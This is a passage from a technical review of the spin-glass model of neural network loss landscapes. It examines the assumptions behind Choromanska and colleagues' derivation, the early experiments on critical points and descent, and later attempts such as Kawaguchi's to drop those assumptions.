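This is an assumption, and it removes the nonlinearity. A ReLU with weight 1 outputs 2 for the input 2 and 0 for the input −2. With ρ = ½, the averaged version outputs 1 and −1. For standard Gaussian inputs, the mean output is about 0.40 for the real ReLU and zero for the averaged version.

As long as all paths from the same input still share its value, the averaged output is a product of matrices, $q\rho\,x^{\top}W_1W_2\cdots W_H$, where $W_k$ contains the weights of layer k. This is a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear units. Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) stops the derivation here and analyses the linear network directly.

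Real path activities are far from independent. In the small network, 20 hidden units and the output unit determine all 1,000 of them, so at most 2²¹ patterns of activity are possible (about two million), compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for separate coin flips. (Choromanska and colleagues put a ReLU on the output unit too, which most practical networks leave out.)

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, tested a weaker version of the assumption that concerns units instead of paths. They recorded the share of inputs that activate each unit and the share of units that each input activates. If units activated independently and with the same probability, both shares would be nearly constant. They tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one, before and after training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit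 images, with either those images or Gaussian noise as input.

With ReLUs, the share of active units varied little from input to input, except when a fully connected network trained on the images received noise. The share of inputs that activate a given unit varied widely from unit to unit, except in an untrained fully connected network that received noise, where it had a fairly sharp peak. Baskerville and colleagues conclude that the assumption is less unreasonable than it sounds for untrained weights, but that some realistic cases clearly violate it. Even constant shares would not establish independence, since units can be active equally often and still switch on together.

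### A separate input for every path

The 100 paths that start at the same input still carry the same number. Choromanska and colleagues replace that number with 100 independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per path, so the small network now has 1,000 random inputs instead of 10. They call this the fully decoupled model. They defend it by writing that no theory of network optimisation existed, with or without the dependencies, and that statistical learning theory relies heavily on independence even for simpler models. But learning theory usually assumes that different training examples are independent, which is a much milder assumption than treating one input as 100 unrelated numbers.

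The band of minima depends on this step. Suppose that the paths keep their shared inputs, that all 210 weights are free to differ, and that the sum of their squares is fixed at r². Up to a constant, the averaged output for an input x is

$$f = x^{\top}W_1W_2w_3 ,$$

where w_3 is the vector of weights into the output unit. At a critical point on the sphere, the gradient is λ times the weights, for some number λ. Taking the inner product of each layer's gradient with that layer's weights gives f = λ‖W_1‖² = λ‖W_2‖² = λ‖w_3‖². If f is not zero, the three layers therefore have the same norm, r/√3. The gradient condition also forces them to line up, with each matrix mapping a single direction onto the next, so f can only be

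$$+\,|x|\left(\tfrac{r}{\sqrt3}\right)^{3}\quad\text{or}\quad-\,|x|\left(\tfrac{r}{\sqrt3}\right)^{3}.$$

Critical points with f = 0 also exist, but none of them is a minimum. Since f is linear in each weight separately, its value at any point is its average over a small cube centred there. If f is zero at the centre, it must be negative somewhere in the cube, and rescaling the weights back to the sphere does not change the sign. Every local minimum is therefore global, and there is no energy gap. Changing the input doesn't create a gap, because it only rotates the first layer's weights and rescales f. The gap in the spin glass comes from disorder, which enters when each path receives its own input.

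Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, study networks with extra connections that skip layers. They derive a polynomial with Gaussian coefficients without assuming that the coefficients are independent, and need independence only when they apply the theorems about critical points. They also restate the assumptions of Choromanska and colleagues and say that these assumptions do not hold, citing the shared inputs as an example.

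### Few distinct weights

In the spin glass, the same N spins appear in every position of a product, whereas in a network the first factor of a path's product always comes from the first layer, the second from the second layer, and so on. To remove this difference, Choromanska and colleagues assume that many of the weights are equal, leaving only s distinct values, and that the same values recur in all layers.

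They take s = N, where N is the H-th root of the number of paths. They write Λ for this root and N for the number of weights. With one output, N is the geometric mean of the widths of the input layer and the hidden layers. Widening the layers increases N, but adding a hidden layer of width N raises H and leaves N unchanged. The table compares the small network with one of a more realistic size.

| | 10-10-10-1 | 784-500-300-1 |
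|---|---|---|
| Weights | 210 | 542,300 |
| Paths | 1,000 | 117,600,000 |
| Spins, N | 10 | about 490 |
| Weights per spin | 21 | about 1,107 |

The evidence they cite for redundancy includes a 2013 paper by Denil and colleagues, which found that up to 95 per cent of a network's parameters can be redundant. The small network has about that much redundancy, with 10 distinct values for 210 weights. In the larger one, keeping 5 per cent would leave about 27,000 free parameters, but the derivation keeps 490, or 0.09 per cent. Denil and colleagues also predicted some parameters from others, which is less restrictive than requiring them to be equal, as the derivation does.

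Choromanska and colleagues then bound the effect on the network's predictions. Suppose that the network with s distinct weights and the original network assign different classes to a fraction ε of the examples, and write each prediction as +1 or −1. The product of the two predictions is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ, so its average is 1 − 2ε. Since the model's inputs are symmetric about zero, the original network predicts each class half the time. The theorem follows after bounding the standard deviations:

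$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{sign}Y_s,\ \operatorname{sign}Y_{\text{full}}\big)\ \ge\ \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.82. A standard deviation of a ±1 variable is at most 1, which gives the slightly better bound 1 − 2ε, or 0.90. The paper defines ε in terms of accuracy, but the proof requires the stricter condition on disagreement. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of the examples can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of them.

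The bound covers the sign of the output but not its size, which affects the loss. It also assumes that a good network with few distinct weights exists. Even if one does, the bound shows only that a particular setting of the original weights has a close match, while a claim about minima and saddles must describe how the loss behaves near each setting. In the small network, sharing weights reduces the number of directions in which they can move from 210 to 10. A minimum over the 10 shared values can easily be a saddle once the 21 copies of each value can vary separately.

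### An even spread

The uniformity assumption is about where the repeated weights sit in the network. There are s^H ordered products of H distinct weights, and Choromanska and colleagues assume that each occurs on about the same number of paths. If Ψ is the total number of paths and t the number on which a given product occurs, then

$$\frac1c\,\frac{\Psi}{s^H}\ \le\ t\ \le\ c\,\frac{\Psi}{s^H}$$

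for some constant c ≥ 1. With s = N, the number of products equals the number of paths, and a perfectly even spread puts each product on exactly one path.

The small network allows such an arrangement. Each of its 21 hidden and output units has ten incoming weights. If the weights into each unit take each of the ten values once, in any order, then each of the 1,000 ordered triples of values occurs on exactly one path.

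The larger network cannot have an even spread over 490 values, because its last layer has only 300 weights. At least 190 of the values, about 39 per cent, therefore never appear in the third position. At least the same share of the triples is missing, which violates the lower limit on t for any value of c. An even spread over this network requires s to be at most 300.

For the evenly spread output Ŷ_s and the actual output Y_s of the network with s distinct weights, Choromanska and colleagues prove the second bound,

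$$\operatorname{corr}(\hat Y_s, Y_s)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{c^2}.$$

At fixed weights, both outputs are sums of independent Gaussian terms, and the proof compares the terms they share with the total in each. If some products occur twice as often as the average and others half as often, c is 2 and the guaranteed correlation is 0.25. The bound adds nothing at s = N, the case used later in the derivation. There are then exactly as many paths as products, so if one product occurs twice, another is missing. Any finite c rules out missing products, so the condition can hold only if every product occurs exactly once.

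For smaller s the bound is informative, but it compares the two outputs at one weight setting at a time, and closely correlated functions can have very different critical points. For example, a straight slope has no minima, but adding a small, rapid ripple creates many and barely changes the correlation with the original slope. The two bounds also cannot be combined to guarantee the whole derivation, because one is about signs and the other is about values. Neither covers replacing the ReLUs with coin flips or the shared inputs with independent ones.

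With a perfect spread and s = N, the averaged output becomes

$$\hat Y = q\rho\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{N} X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}w_{i_2}\cdots w_{i_H}.$$

The architecture alone does not determine the number of spins in this formula. If the network has only s distinct weights, each product of weights occurs on several paths, and the sum of those paths' independent Gaussian inputs is again Gaussian. This gives an H-spin model with s spins instead of N. Under the redundancy argument, s can be any number for which the predictions stay accurate.

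### Weights of fixed norm

Choromanska and colleagues then fix the average squared value of the distinct weights at a constant. Dividing each weight by the square root of that constant puts the weights on the sphere of radius √N.

Baskerville and colleagues consider this step easy to justify because it resembles L2 regularisation, a common training method that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. But the penalty only discourages large weights, and the constraint also prevents the weights from all being small. The constraint matters because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a positive number b multiplies the output by b^H. On the sphere, training can change only the direction of the weight vector, so it cannot increase the output this way.

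*A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) suggests that much of spin-glass theory would carry over from the sphere to random functions on the whole space. The band's sharp upper edge might not, because Bray and Dean found no such edge for the Gaussian functions they studied in flat space.

### From the output to the loss

The derivation so far concerns the network's output, but training minimises a loss. Choromanska and colleagues consider two losses for a label y, the absolute loss |y − Y| and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yY). They define each as an average over the random path activities, then replace Y with the averaged output Ŷ. Both losses are convex in the output, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged output is at most the average loss. Choromanska and colleagues do not bound the difference.

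For the absolute loss, they choose the labels to be S and −S, where S is the largest value that Ŷ takes anywhere on the sphere. The output can then never exceed a positive label, and the absolute value drops out:

$$|y-\hat Y| = \begin{cases} S-\hat Y, & y=S,\\ S+\hat Y, & y=-S.\end{cases}$$

The coefficients X are symmetric about zero, so Ŷ and −Ŷ have the same distribution, and both cases amount to a constant plus a random polynomial.

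Labels normally come from the data, but S is the most extreme output that the network can produce for that input. In a three-layer model with 490 spins, S is about 37 times the standard deviation of the output at a fixed weight setting. With this label, the loss is close to S at random initial weights and zero at the ground state. The energy gap therefore corresponds to the loss that remains when descent stops at the threshold, which is a fraction (E_0 − E_∞)/E_0 of the initial loss. This fraction is 1.4 per cent for three layers of weights and 11 per cent for ten.

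For the hinge loss, with labels y = ±1, Choromanska and colleagues write the loss as M(1 − yŶ). In a real network, M is 1 if yY is below 1 and 0 otherwise, so the output determines M. They replace M with a coin flip that is independent of the output and has a constant probability ρ′ of being 1. The average loss is then ρ′(1 − yŶ), which is again a constant plus a multiple of the output. Baskerville and colleagues use similar replacements for the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, and describe their arguments as only heuristic.

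After dropping the constants and setting q = N^{−(H−1)/2}, Choromanska and colleagues arrive at

$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac{1}{N^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{N}X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H},\qquad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i^2=1 .$$

(An earlier formula for q in the same paper has a different power, but a constant factor does not move the critical points.) This is the Hamiltonian of the pure spherical p-spin model with p = H. For the 10-10-10-1 network it is

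$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i,j,k=1}^{10}X_{ijk}\,w_iw_jw_k ,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{10}w_i^2=10 .$$

### What the linear loss removes

Kawaguchi points out that this final expression for the loss contains neither the labels nor the nonlinear activation. For a single example, changing the label inverts the landscape, so minima become maxima. The inverted landscape has the same statistics as the original, so the theorems about critical points give the same results for both.

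The linear version also removes the hinge loss's lower bound of zero. Once a hinge loss reaches zero for an example, that example stops influencing the weights. In the linear version, the loss keeps falling as yŶ grows beyond 1 and eventually becomes negative by an amount proportional to N. The absolute loss does reach zero at its global minimum, but where it does so depends on the choice of S as the label. With an ordinary label, such as 1, the output would match the label exactly on a whole surface of weight settings, and every point on that surface would be a global minimum. With S as the label, the only global minima are the isolated points where the output is largest.

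The derivation also works with one random input at a time, whereas the training loss is an average over n examples. Suppose that each example x_m has its own independent coefficients and a label y_m = ±1. Averaging the linear losses gives another H-spin polynomial, with coefficients

$$\bar X_{i_1\dots i_H}=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}y_m X^{(m)}_{i_1\dots i_H},$$

which are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/n. The landscape is statistically the same as for one example, except that all energies are smaller by a factor of √n. More data would therefore leave the number of minima and the relative size of the gap unchanged.

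In a real network, the average of many nonlinear losses is low only if the weights suit most of the examples at once. The landscape therefore depends on how many examples there are and how they are related, unlike that of the linear loss. *Local minima in training of neural networks* objects more broadly that most of the steps in this derivation and in Kawaguchi's do not hold for data sets and models of finite size.

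### The caveat and the four conclusions

Choromanska and colleagues concede that their assumptions may be unrealistic, and rely on experiments to show that real networks behave like the decoupled model despite the dependencies. Later in 2015, three of them (Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous) asked other researchers in *Open Problem* whether some of the assumptions could be dropped and a stronger connection obtained. Kawaguchi counts seven assumptions in that paper and describes two as unrealistic, the one that makes path activity independent of the data and the one that gives every path its own input. *On the energy landscape of deep networks* (2015) derives a spin-glass Hamiltonian differently, by treating the weights as sparse random variables.

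Choromanska and colleagues draw four conclusions about large networks from the Hamiltonian and the theorems of Auffinger and colleagues. The first two are that low-index critical points lie in a band and that this band is divided into layers. Both are theorems about the pure spherical model with H ≥ 3, and they apply to a network only to the extent that the derivation does.

The third conclusion is that the global minimum becomes harder to find as the network grows. It rests on the lower bound on the climb between minima and the argument from the relative numbers of saddles and minima. Neither is a theorem about the running time of SGD or any other algorithm, although the abstract presents the conclusion as proved.

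The fourth conclusion is that failing to find the global minimum does not matter in practice, because the global minimum often overfits. The abstract includes this in the same sentence as the claim of proof, but this conclusion does not follow from the Hamiltonian. In the decoupled model, a new example has its own coefficients, independent of those that shaped the landscape during training. For weights chosen beforehand, the output on that example is Gaussian with mean zero, so its sign matches the label half the time. This is true of every minimum in the band, including the global one.

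## The first experiments, 2014 and 2015

The derivation bounds few of its errors, so the case for the analogy depended on experiments. Dauphin and colleagues published the first in June 2014, some months before the derivation appeared. Two sets of experiments from New York University followed within a year.

### Error and index in small networks

Bray and Dean had found that critical points of random Gaussian functions have more descending directions when their values are higher. Dauphin and colleagues wanted to know whether this also holds for the loss of a network, so they needed to find saddles as well as minima. Gradient descent moves away from saddles, so they used Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by its eigenvalue. Near a critical point, the gradient along eigenvector i is λ_i v_i, where v_i is the displacement from that point. The Newton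 step is therefore −v_i, which leads to the critical point whether λ_i is positive or negative.

They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST digits reduced to 10×10 pixels and ran 200 Newton searches. Half the searches started near weights the network had passed through in one of 20 training runs, and half started from random weights. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained 100 three-layer networks for between 10 and 300 epochs (passes through the data) and then switched to Newton's method. In both cases, the critical points they found lay along a curve, with the fraction of descending directions rising with the loss.

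The eigenvalues agreed less well with the theory. Their distribution did shift towards negative values as the loss rose, but it was not a semicircle and had a large peak at zero. Four of the same researchers had explained in an earlier report, *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014), that the eigenvalues of a random Gaussian function are densest at zero only where the function is about halfway between its lowest and highest values. Dauphin and colleagues took the peak to mean that every critical point of a network's loss has a plateau around it.

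A rising curve is also weak evidence for an energy gap. In the spherical model with two spins per term, the index rises steadily with the energy even though every minimum is global. The curve supports the claim that high critical points are saddles, but it doesn't show how far the minima lie above the lowest value.

Later work cast doubt on whether the searches had found critical points. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) showed that Newton-type searches can stop where the gradient is not zero but the loss has no curvature along it. For example, the one-variable function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x has a single critical point, at x = −3. Its slope also has a local minimum at x = √2, where it is still 3.34, and a search that keeps reducing the size of the slope can stop there.

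Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches for critical points on a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, using MNIST images reduced to 4×4 pixels. Only 14 per cent ended at likely critical points. Another 28 per cent ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended at neither. Yet the points with a small gradient, most of them not critical, traced the same rising curve of loss against index as in 2014. The likely critical points were off the curve, with a low index and the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero.

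They could not repeat the 2014 experiment exactly, because Dauphin and colleagues had not reported how small a gradient they required. So the relation between loss and index seems to hold where the gradient is small, but the experiment does not establish it for the critical points that the theory describes.

### Descent on simulated spin glasses

The theorems on critical points do not establish where descent ends, so both New York teams simulated the spin glass. Choromanska and colleagues ran SGD from 1,000 random starting points at each of seven sizes from 25 to 500 spins. Sagun and colleagues ran 5,000 descents per size on the model with p = 3. They drew the N³ coefficients once, then repeatedly took a gradient step and rescaled back to the sphere until the gradient had shrunk to about 10⁻⁵.

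Both teams found that small systems often stopped at poor minima with widely scattered energies, whereas large ones ended in a narrow range of energies just above the threshold of −1.633N.

This agrees with the prediction that descent stops at the threshold, but 500 spins are too few to test it sharply. For p = 3, the whole gap is only 12 units of energy at this size, about half the standard deviation of the energy at a given point. An approximate evaluation of Auffinger and colleagues' exact identity for the mean number of minima places most minima around −1.57N. That is about 0.06 per spin above the threshold, more than twice the gap, and the distance shrinks only like 1/√N. On average, fewer than a hundred critical points lie below the threshold, so picking a minimum at random would almost always give an energy above the threshold too.

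Sagun and colleagues also simulated a version with a layered structure. It has three groups of N spins, each group on its own sphere, and every term takes one spin from each:

$$\tilde H(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i,j,k=1}^{N}x_{ijk}\,w^{(1)}_i w^{(2)}_j w^{(3)}_k .$$

This model drops one of the derivation's artificial steps, the reuse of the same weights in every layer. Large systems again ended in a narrow band of energies, lower than before. Sagun and colleagues did not know this model's ground state. They guessed, without proof, that the ratio of the ground state to the floor (their name for the threshold) would be the same as in the ordinary cubic model.

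The Kac–Rice calculation supports their guess. At energy Nu, the Hessian's eigenvalues fill a semicircle of radius 2√2 centred at −u, so the threshold is −2.83N. The complexity per spin is the same function as in the cubic model, with all energies multiplied by √3. The ground state is therefore no lower than −2.87N, and the gap is at most 1.4 per cent of the depth. So the band does not depend on sharing weights between layers, although every triple of spins in this model still has its own random coefficient.

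### A thousand networks of each size

To compare the spin glass with real networks, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, with 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 units in a single hidden layer. The data were again MNIST digits reduced to 10×10 pixels. Each network started from random weights and trained for 200 epochs with SGD. The final losses varied less from run to run in the larger networks, and histograms of those losses looked much like the ones for the spin glass.

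A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so H = 2 and the derivation leads to the quadratic model, which has no gap and no poor minima. Repeated descents on this landscape should all reach the same energy if they run long enough. Experiments on these networks therefore could not test the prediction of a band of minima. The paper's theoretical plots, which do show a band, are for H = 3.

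The histograms also show losses on test images, whereas the spin-glass energy stands for the training loss. The losses had to be rescaled before results for different sizes could be shown on one plot. In theory, the spin-glass energy scales with N, so it is divided by N. For the networks, Choromanska and colleagues found that the mean loss roughly followed a curve proportional to $e^{\alpha n^{\beta}}$, where n is the number of hidden units. They fitted α and β, then divided the losses by this curve. The fit makes the means nearly equal, so the histograms' positions carry no information and only their narrowing can serve as evidence.

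The spread between training runs can also narrow for reasons unrelated to spin glasses. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) trained 100 networks at each width, again with one hidden layer. They separated the variation in predictions due to the training sample from the variation due to random starting weights and SGD. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, the variation due to starting weights and SGD fell with width once the networks were overparameterised. They point out that if every run reaches a global minimum, the runs must agree closely on the training set. The same narrowing would then occur on a loss surface with no energy gap. This explanation may not apply to the smallest of the New York networks, which probably had too few weights to fit all of MNIST.

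The 2020 review *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* nevertheless describes the experiments as numerical evidence that the spin-glass picture holds qualitatively for large networks. The experiments do support the broader observation that large networks train more consistently than small ones.

### Checks on the solutions

To check that SGD had not stopped at high saddles, Choromanska and colleagues computed the Hessian at each solution for networks of 10 to 100 hidden units. They set eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in size to zero and counted the remaining negative ones. These made up about 1 per cent or less of the total, a proportion they describe as very low.

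An index of 1 per cent of the directions is not low by the standard of the spin glass. The theorems place critical points in the band if their index stays fixed as N grows, but 1 per cent of the directions grows with N. In the pure spherical model, a critical point with 1 per cent of its directions leading down typically reaches about 93 per cent of the threshold's depth. For p = 3, its energy is 0.11 per spin above the threshold, more than four times the width of the gap. This conversion is only a rough guide for networks, whose Hessians have a different distribution of eigenvalues, but the measured index does not show that the solutions lie in a band of minima.

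A second check compared SGD with simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts one that increases the loss. Annealing uses no gradients, so saddles do not slow it the way they slow SGD. On a subset of MNIST, SGD did at least as well as annealing. This makes it less likely that SGD was getting stuck at poor saddles, though annealing could have had difficulties of its own.

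Choromanska and colleagues also used simulated annealing to test the redundancy assumption. They restricted each weight to one of three values, evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and accuracy fell by less than 2.5 per cent. However, the derivation requires a different kind of redundancy, in which it is fixed in advance which weights are equal, but their shared values can vary. In the experiment, the three values were fixed and the search chose one for each weight.

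### Training loss and test loss

The claim that the global minimum does not matter in practice rests mainly on the correlation between final training loss and test loss, which Choromanska and colleagues measured across the 1,000 networks of each size. The correlation fell steadily as the networks grew, from 0.76 at 25 hidden units through 0.69, 0.60 and 0.53 to 0.41 at 500. They concluded that searching for the lowest possible training loss is of limited use for improving performance on new data.

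A smaller spread of training losses would lower the correlation by itself. Suppose that the test loss is a fixed multiple of the training loss plus unrelated noise. If the spread of training losses shrinks by a factor of 2.6 relative to the noise, the correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.41, even though a given reduction in training loss still lowers the test loss by the same amount on average. The correlation stayed positive at every network size, so networks with a lower training loss still tended to have a lower test loss. Since nobody knew the global minimum of these networks, the experiment could not show that reaching it would cause overfitting.

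### Students with a known minimum

Measuring a gap requires knowing the lowest possible loss, so Sagun and colleagues designed an experiment to provide it. They trained a teacher network, with layers of 784, 500, 300 and 10 units, on half of the MNIST training images. They replaced the labels of the other half with the teacher's output probabilities, for example 90 per cent for a 6 and 10 per cent for a 0, and trained student networks on these soft labels. A student at least as large as the teacher can copy it exactly. Permuting the hidden units gives a vast number of further copies, and Sagun and colleagues state that all of them are guaranteed to have zero loss.

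The table gives their results for the students and for networks trained on the full MNIST training set with ordinary labels. GD is gradient descent on all examples at once.

| Hidden layers | Labels | Method | Training cost | Errors on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | Soft | SGD | 0.0183 | 326 |
| 250, 150 | Soft | SGD | 0.0172 | 276 |
| 500, 300 | Soft | SGD | 0.0170 | 265 |
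| 1200, 1200 | Soft | SGD | 0.0168 | 257 |
| 50, 50 | Ordinary | GD | 0.000452 | 299 |
| 50, 50 | Ordinary | SGD | 0.000386 | 256 |
| 500, 300 | Ordinary | GD | 0.000155 | 194 |
| 500, 300 | Ordinary | SGD | 0.000138 | 174 |

The student networks' training cost levelled off near 0.017, and making the networks larger hardly lowered it. Sagun and colleagues conjectured that this level is the floor of the students' landscape and corresponds to the spin-glass threshold.

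Whether the lowest cost was really zero depends on the loss. They trained the teacher with cross-entropy and do not name a different loss for the students. If a soft label gives class c the probability q_c and the student gives it p_c, the cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_c q_c\log p_c=-\sum_c q_c\log q_c+\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The second sum is zero when the student's output matches the teacher's and positive otherwise. The first sum is the entropy of the label, which does not depend on the student and is positive unless the teacher gives all the probability to one digit. An average entropy of 0.017 requires very little uncertainty, since a label that gives 99.76 per cent to one digit and the rest to another has that much.

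The reported costs suggest that the loss was cross-entropy. The student with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units had a test cost of 0.125. Its 265 misclassified digits could contribute at most 0.053 to an average squared error, so the rest would have to come from surprisingly large errors on the digits it classified correctly. Cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the labels, which would also explain why students of four very different sizes levelled off at almost the same cost, and why the same architecture reached a cost about 120 times lower on ordinary labels, whose entropy is zero. Sagun and colleagues do not report the teacher's own cost on its soft labels, which would have settled the question.

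Even if the minimum was zero, SGD could have stalled at a loss that could still be reduced. Sagun and colleagues allow that it may only have slowed down in a very flat region. Dauphin and colleagues had already seen such a case in an autoencoder with seven hidden layers. After SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0, they switched to their saddle-free Newton method, which moves quickly away from saddles because it divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the absolute value of the eigenvalue. The error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69.

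These networks have three layers of weights, so they correspond to a spin glass with a gap, unlike networks with a single hidden layer. For H = 3, the derivation for the absolute loss implies that 1.4 per cent of the initial loss remains when descent stops. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a cross-entropy of log 10, or 2.30, and 1.4 per cent of this is 0.032. The students' losses fell below 0.032, and the network with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units ended at 0.006 per cent of 2.30 on ordinary labels. The comparison is loose because the derivation does not cover cross-entropy, but it shows no sign of a gap of the predicted size.

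Sagun and colleagues had denied any direct equivalence between spin glasses and networks, because spins and weights are connected differently. They did not offer their results as a test of that derivation, and a wrong value for the gap would not refute their more modest proposal. They proposed that many high-dimensional landscapes have a floor that ordinary descent cannot pass in a reasonable time. Their main evidence for such a floor in networks was the student experiment, and the soft labels weaken that evidence.

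### Descent with and without noise

Sagun and colleagues tested a common explanation for the success of SGD, that its noise helps it escape poor minima. They began with the spin glass, writing its energy as a sum of P independent random fields and following the gradient of one field at a time. SGD and ordinary gradient descent both reached the energy floor. SGD stopped slightly higher, on the walls of a well, and Sagun and colleagues note that gradient descent could continue from there to the bottom of the well.

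On MNIST, the training costs of the two methods fell along almost the same curve, though SGD finished 11 to 15 per cent lower and made 10 to 14 per cent fewer errors on the test images. Noise therefore was not needed to get past bad minima in these networks. This fits the spin-glass model, in which all the minima that descent can reach lie at about the same level, but it would also be expected if the networks had no bad minima in the path of descent. The training costs were still falling slowly when the runs ended, so the final values were not the lowest possible, and later researchers trained larger networks to zero training error.

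## Attempts to drop the assumptions, 2015 to 2022

The early experiments did not settle whether the derivation's assumptions were harmless. At the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Choromanska and colleagues asked whether theorists could drop some of them to establish a stronger connection between networks and spin glasses. They counted seven assumptions and marked five as plausible (p) and two as unrealistic (u). The table is based on the account in Kawaguchi's paper.

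| Label | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A1p | Every path is active with the same probability |
| A2p | The inputs are Gaussian |
| A3p, A4p | The network has few distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections |
| A5u | Path activity does not depend on the inputs or the weights |
| A6u | Every path has its own independent input |
| A7p | The weights lie on a sphere |

The 784-500-300-1 network cannot satisfy the even-spread assumption, so calling that assumption "plausible" is generous. The two unrealistic assumptions matter most because A5u makes the network linear and A6u creates the energy gap.

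### Sparse random weights and an added field

In *On the energy landscape of deep networks*, Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto try to drop A6u by letting paths share inputs. They make the network so sparse that, they argue, the dependent paths contribute little to the loss. Each layer has N units, and each unit has on average only N^(1/p) non-zero incoming weights, drawn at random, where p is the number of hidden layers. The units output 0 or 1 instead of using ReLUs. From this model they obtain the pure p-spin Hamiltonian, so the gap is the same as before.

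Their derivation keeps the sphere and a limited set of weight values, and it introduces a new inconsistency. It relies on the weights being random to simplify the loss, but then treats them as spins that training can adjust, and trained weights are no longer random. The loss is also the fraction of wrong answers, which lies between 0 and 1 and is constant over regions of weight space because the units switch abruptly. A smooth Gaussian polynomial can at best approximate this loss.

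The more original part of the paper concerns what happens after one adds a random linear term, Σh_iσ_i, to the spin-glass energy. This is the magnetic field from the two-spin example. If its entries have standard deviation ν and the spin-glass coefficients have unit variance, earlier results by the physicist Yan Fyodorov give a critical strength of

$$\nu_c=\sqrt{p(p-2)} .$$

When the field strength ν is well below ν_c, the landscape has exponentially many critical points. The number is roughly proportional to N in a narrow range around ν_c, and well above ν_c only a minimum and a maximum remain. Chaudhari and Soatto ran 20,000 descents on a model with p = 3 and 100 spins. With almost no field, the end points were on average about as far apart as random directions, but at ν = 3 they nearly coincided.

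A strong field closes the gap only for the combined energy. For p = 3 and ν = ν_c, a standard calculation gives a minimum combined energy of −√6 N, or −2.45N. Half of this comes from the field, so the original energy there is −1.22N, well above the threshold of −1.633N. To lower the original energy further, descent has to continue as the field weakens, which brings back the original landscape with the same threshold and gap.

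The paper also states that the field moves each local minimum by only about N^(−1/3), which cannot be true at these strengths. The field adds a gradient of length ν√N, and the curvature at a minimum does not grow with N, so the minimum must move a distance of order √N, comparable to the radius of the sphere. A single surviving minimum also could not lie close to exponentially many old minima, because nearly all of the old ones are at right angles to one another.

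Chaudhari and Soatto turned the idea into a training method, AnnealSGD, which adds a random vector to the gradient. The vector's direction stays fixed while its size gradually shrinks. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the test error of a convolutional network from 8.42 to 7.95 per cent, averaged over two runs. Drawing a new random vector at every step gave 8.16 per cent, so keeping the direction fixed seems to have helped. But they tuned the vector's size by trial and error, and a lower test error does not show that the method reached a lower training loss, let alone crossed a threshold.

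### Kawaguchi's landscape without a gap

Kawaguchi (2016) dropped far more. He kept the parts of A1p and A5u that turn path activity into coin flips, and discarded the other five assumptions. His loss is the squared error over all the training examples, with any number of outputs:

$$\mathcal L(W)=\tfrac12\big\|\mathbb E_A[\hat Y(W,X)]-Y\big\|^2 .$$

Here Ŷ contains the network's outputs, Y contains the correct answers, and the average is over path activity. As in the 2014 derivation, averaging leaves a deep linear network. Kawaguchi proved that every local minimum of this network's loss is global, so there is no energy gap. The proof holds for any depth and layer widths, under mild conditions on the data (such as no more outputs than inputs).

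Kawaguchi's theorem holds for linear networks, but its extension to ReLU networks depends on averaging the output before computing the error. Averaging the squared error instead would add the variance of the output, which also depends on the weights, and the theorem does not cover that loss.

A single ReLU with one weight w, input 1 and correct answer 1 shows how much the averaging removes. Its squared error is

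$$\tfrac12\big(\max(w,0)-1\big)^2 .$$

For every negative w, the unit outputs 0 and the loss is ½. The slope there is zero, so gradient descent that starts at a negative weight stays there, although w = 1 would give zero loss. Averaging, with the scale that Kawaguchi chooses, removes the nonlinearity and with it the flat region of poor minima. The output becomes w, and the loss becomes ½(w − 1)², which has one minimum.

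Kawaguchi's analysis and that of Choromanska and colleagues both assume the independence of path activity (A5u), which only makes the network linear. Kawaguchi's landscape has no poor minima, while the spin-glass landscape has exponentially many because Choromanska and colleagues also assume that the inputs on different paths are independent (A6u). In the 10-10-10-1 network with shared inputs, the output depends on the weights only through the product W_1W_2w_3, a vector of ten numbers. The squared error is a convex function of those ten numbers, and the only source of non-convexity is that many settings of the weights give the same product. If each of the 1,000 paths has its own input, the weights can no longer be reduced to ten numbers, and the output becomes a random cubic polynomial with 1,000 coefficients.

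The choice of loss does not explain the difference. The 2014 derivation, if stopped before the decoupling step, shows that a linear loss on the sphere also has no poor minima when paths share their inputs. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends Kawaguchi's conclusion to every convex, differentiable loss, under a condition on the widths of the layers, and shows that poor minima can occur if the loss has corners. The absolute and hinge losses have corners, but the 2014 derivation replaces them with linear functions before it reaches the spin glass.

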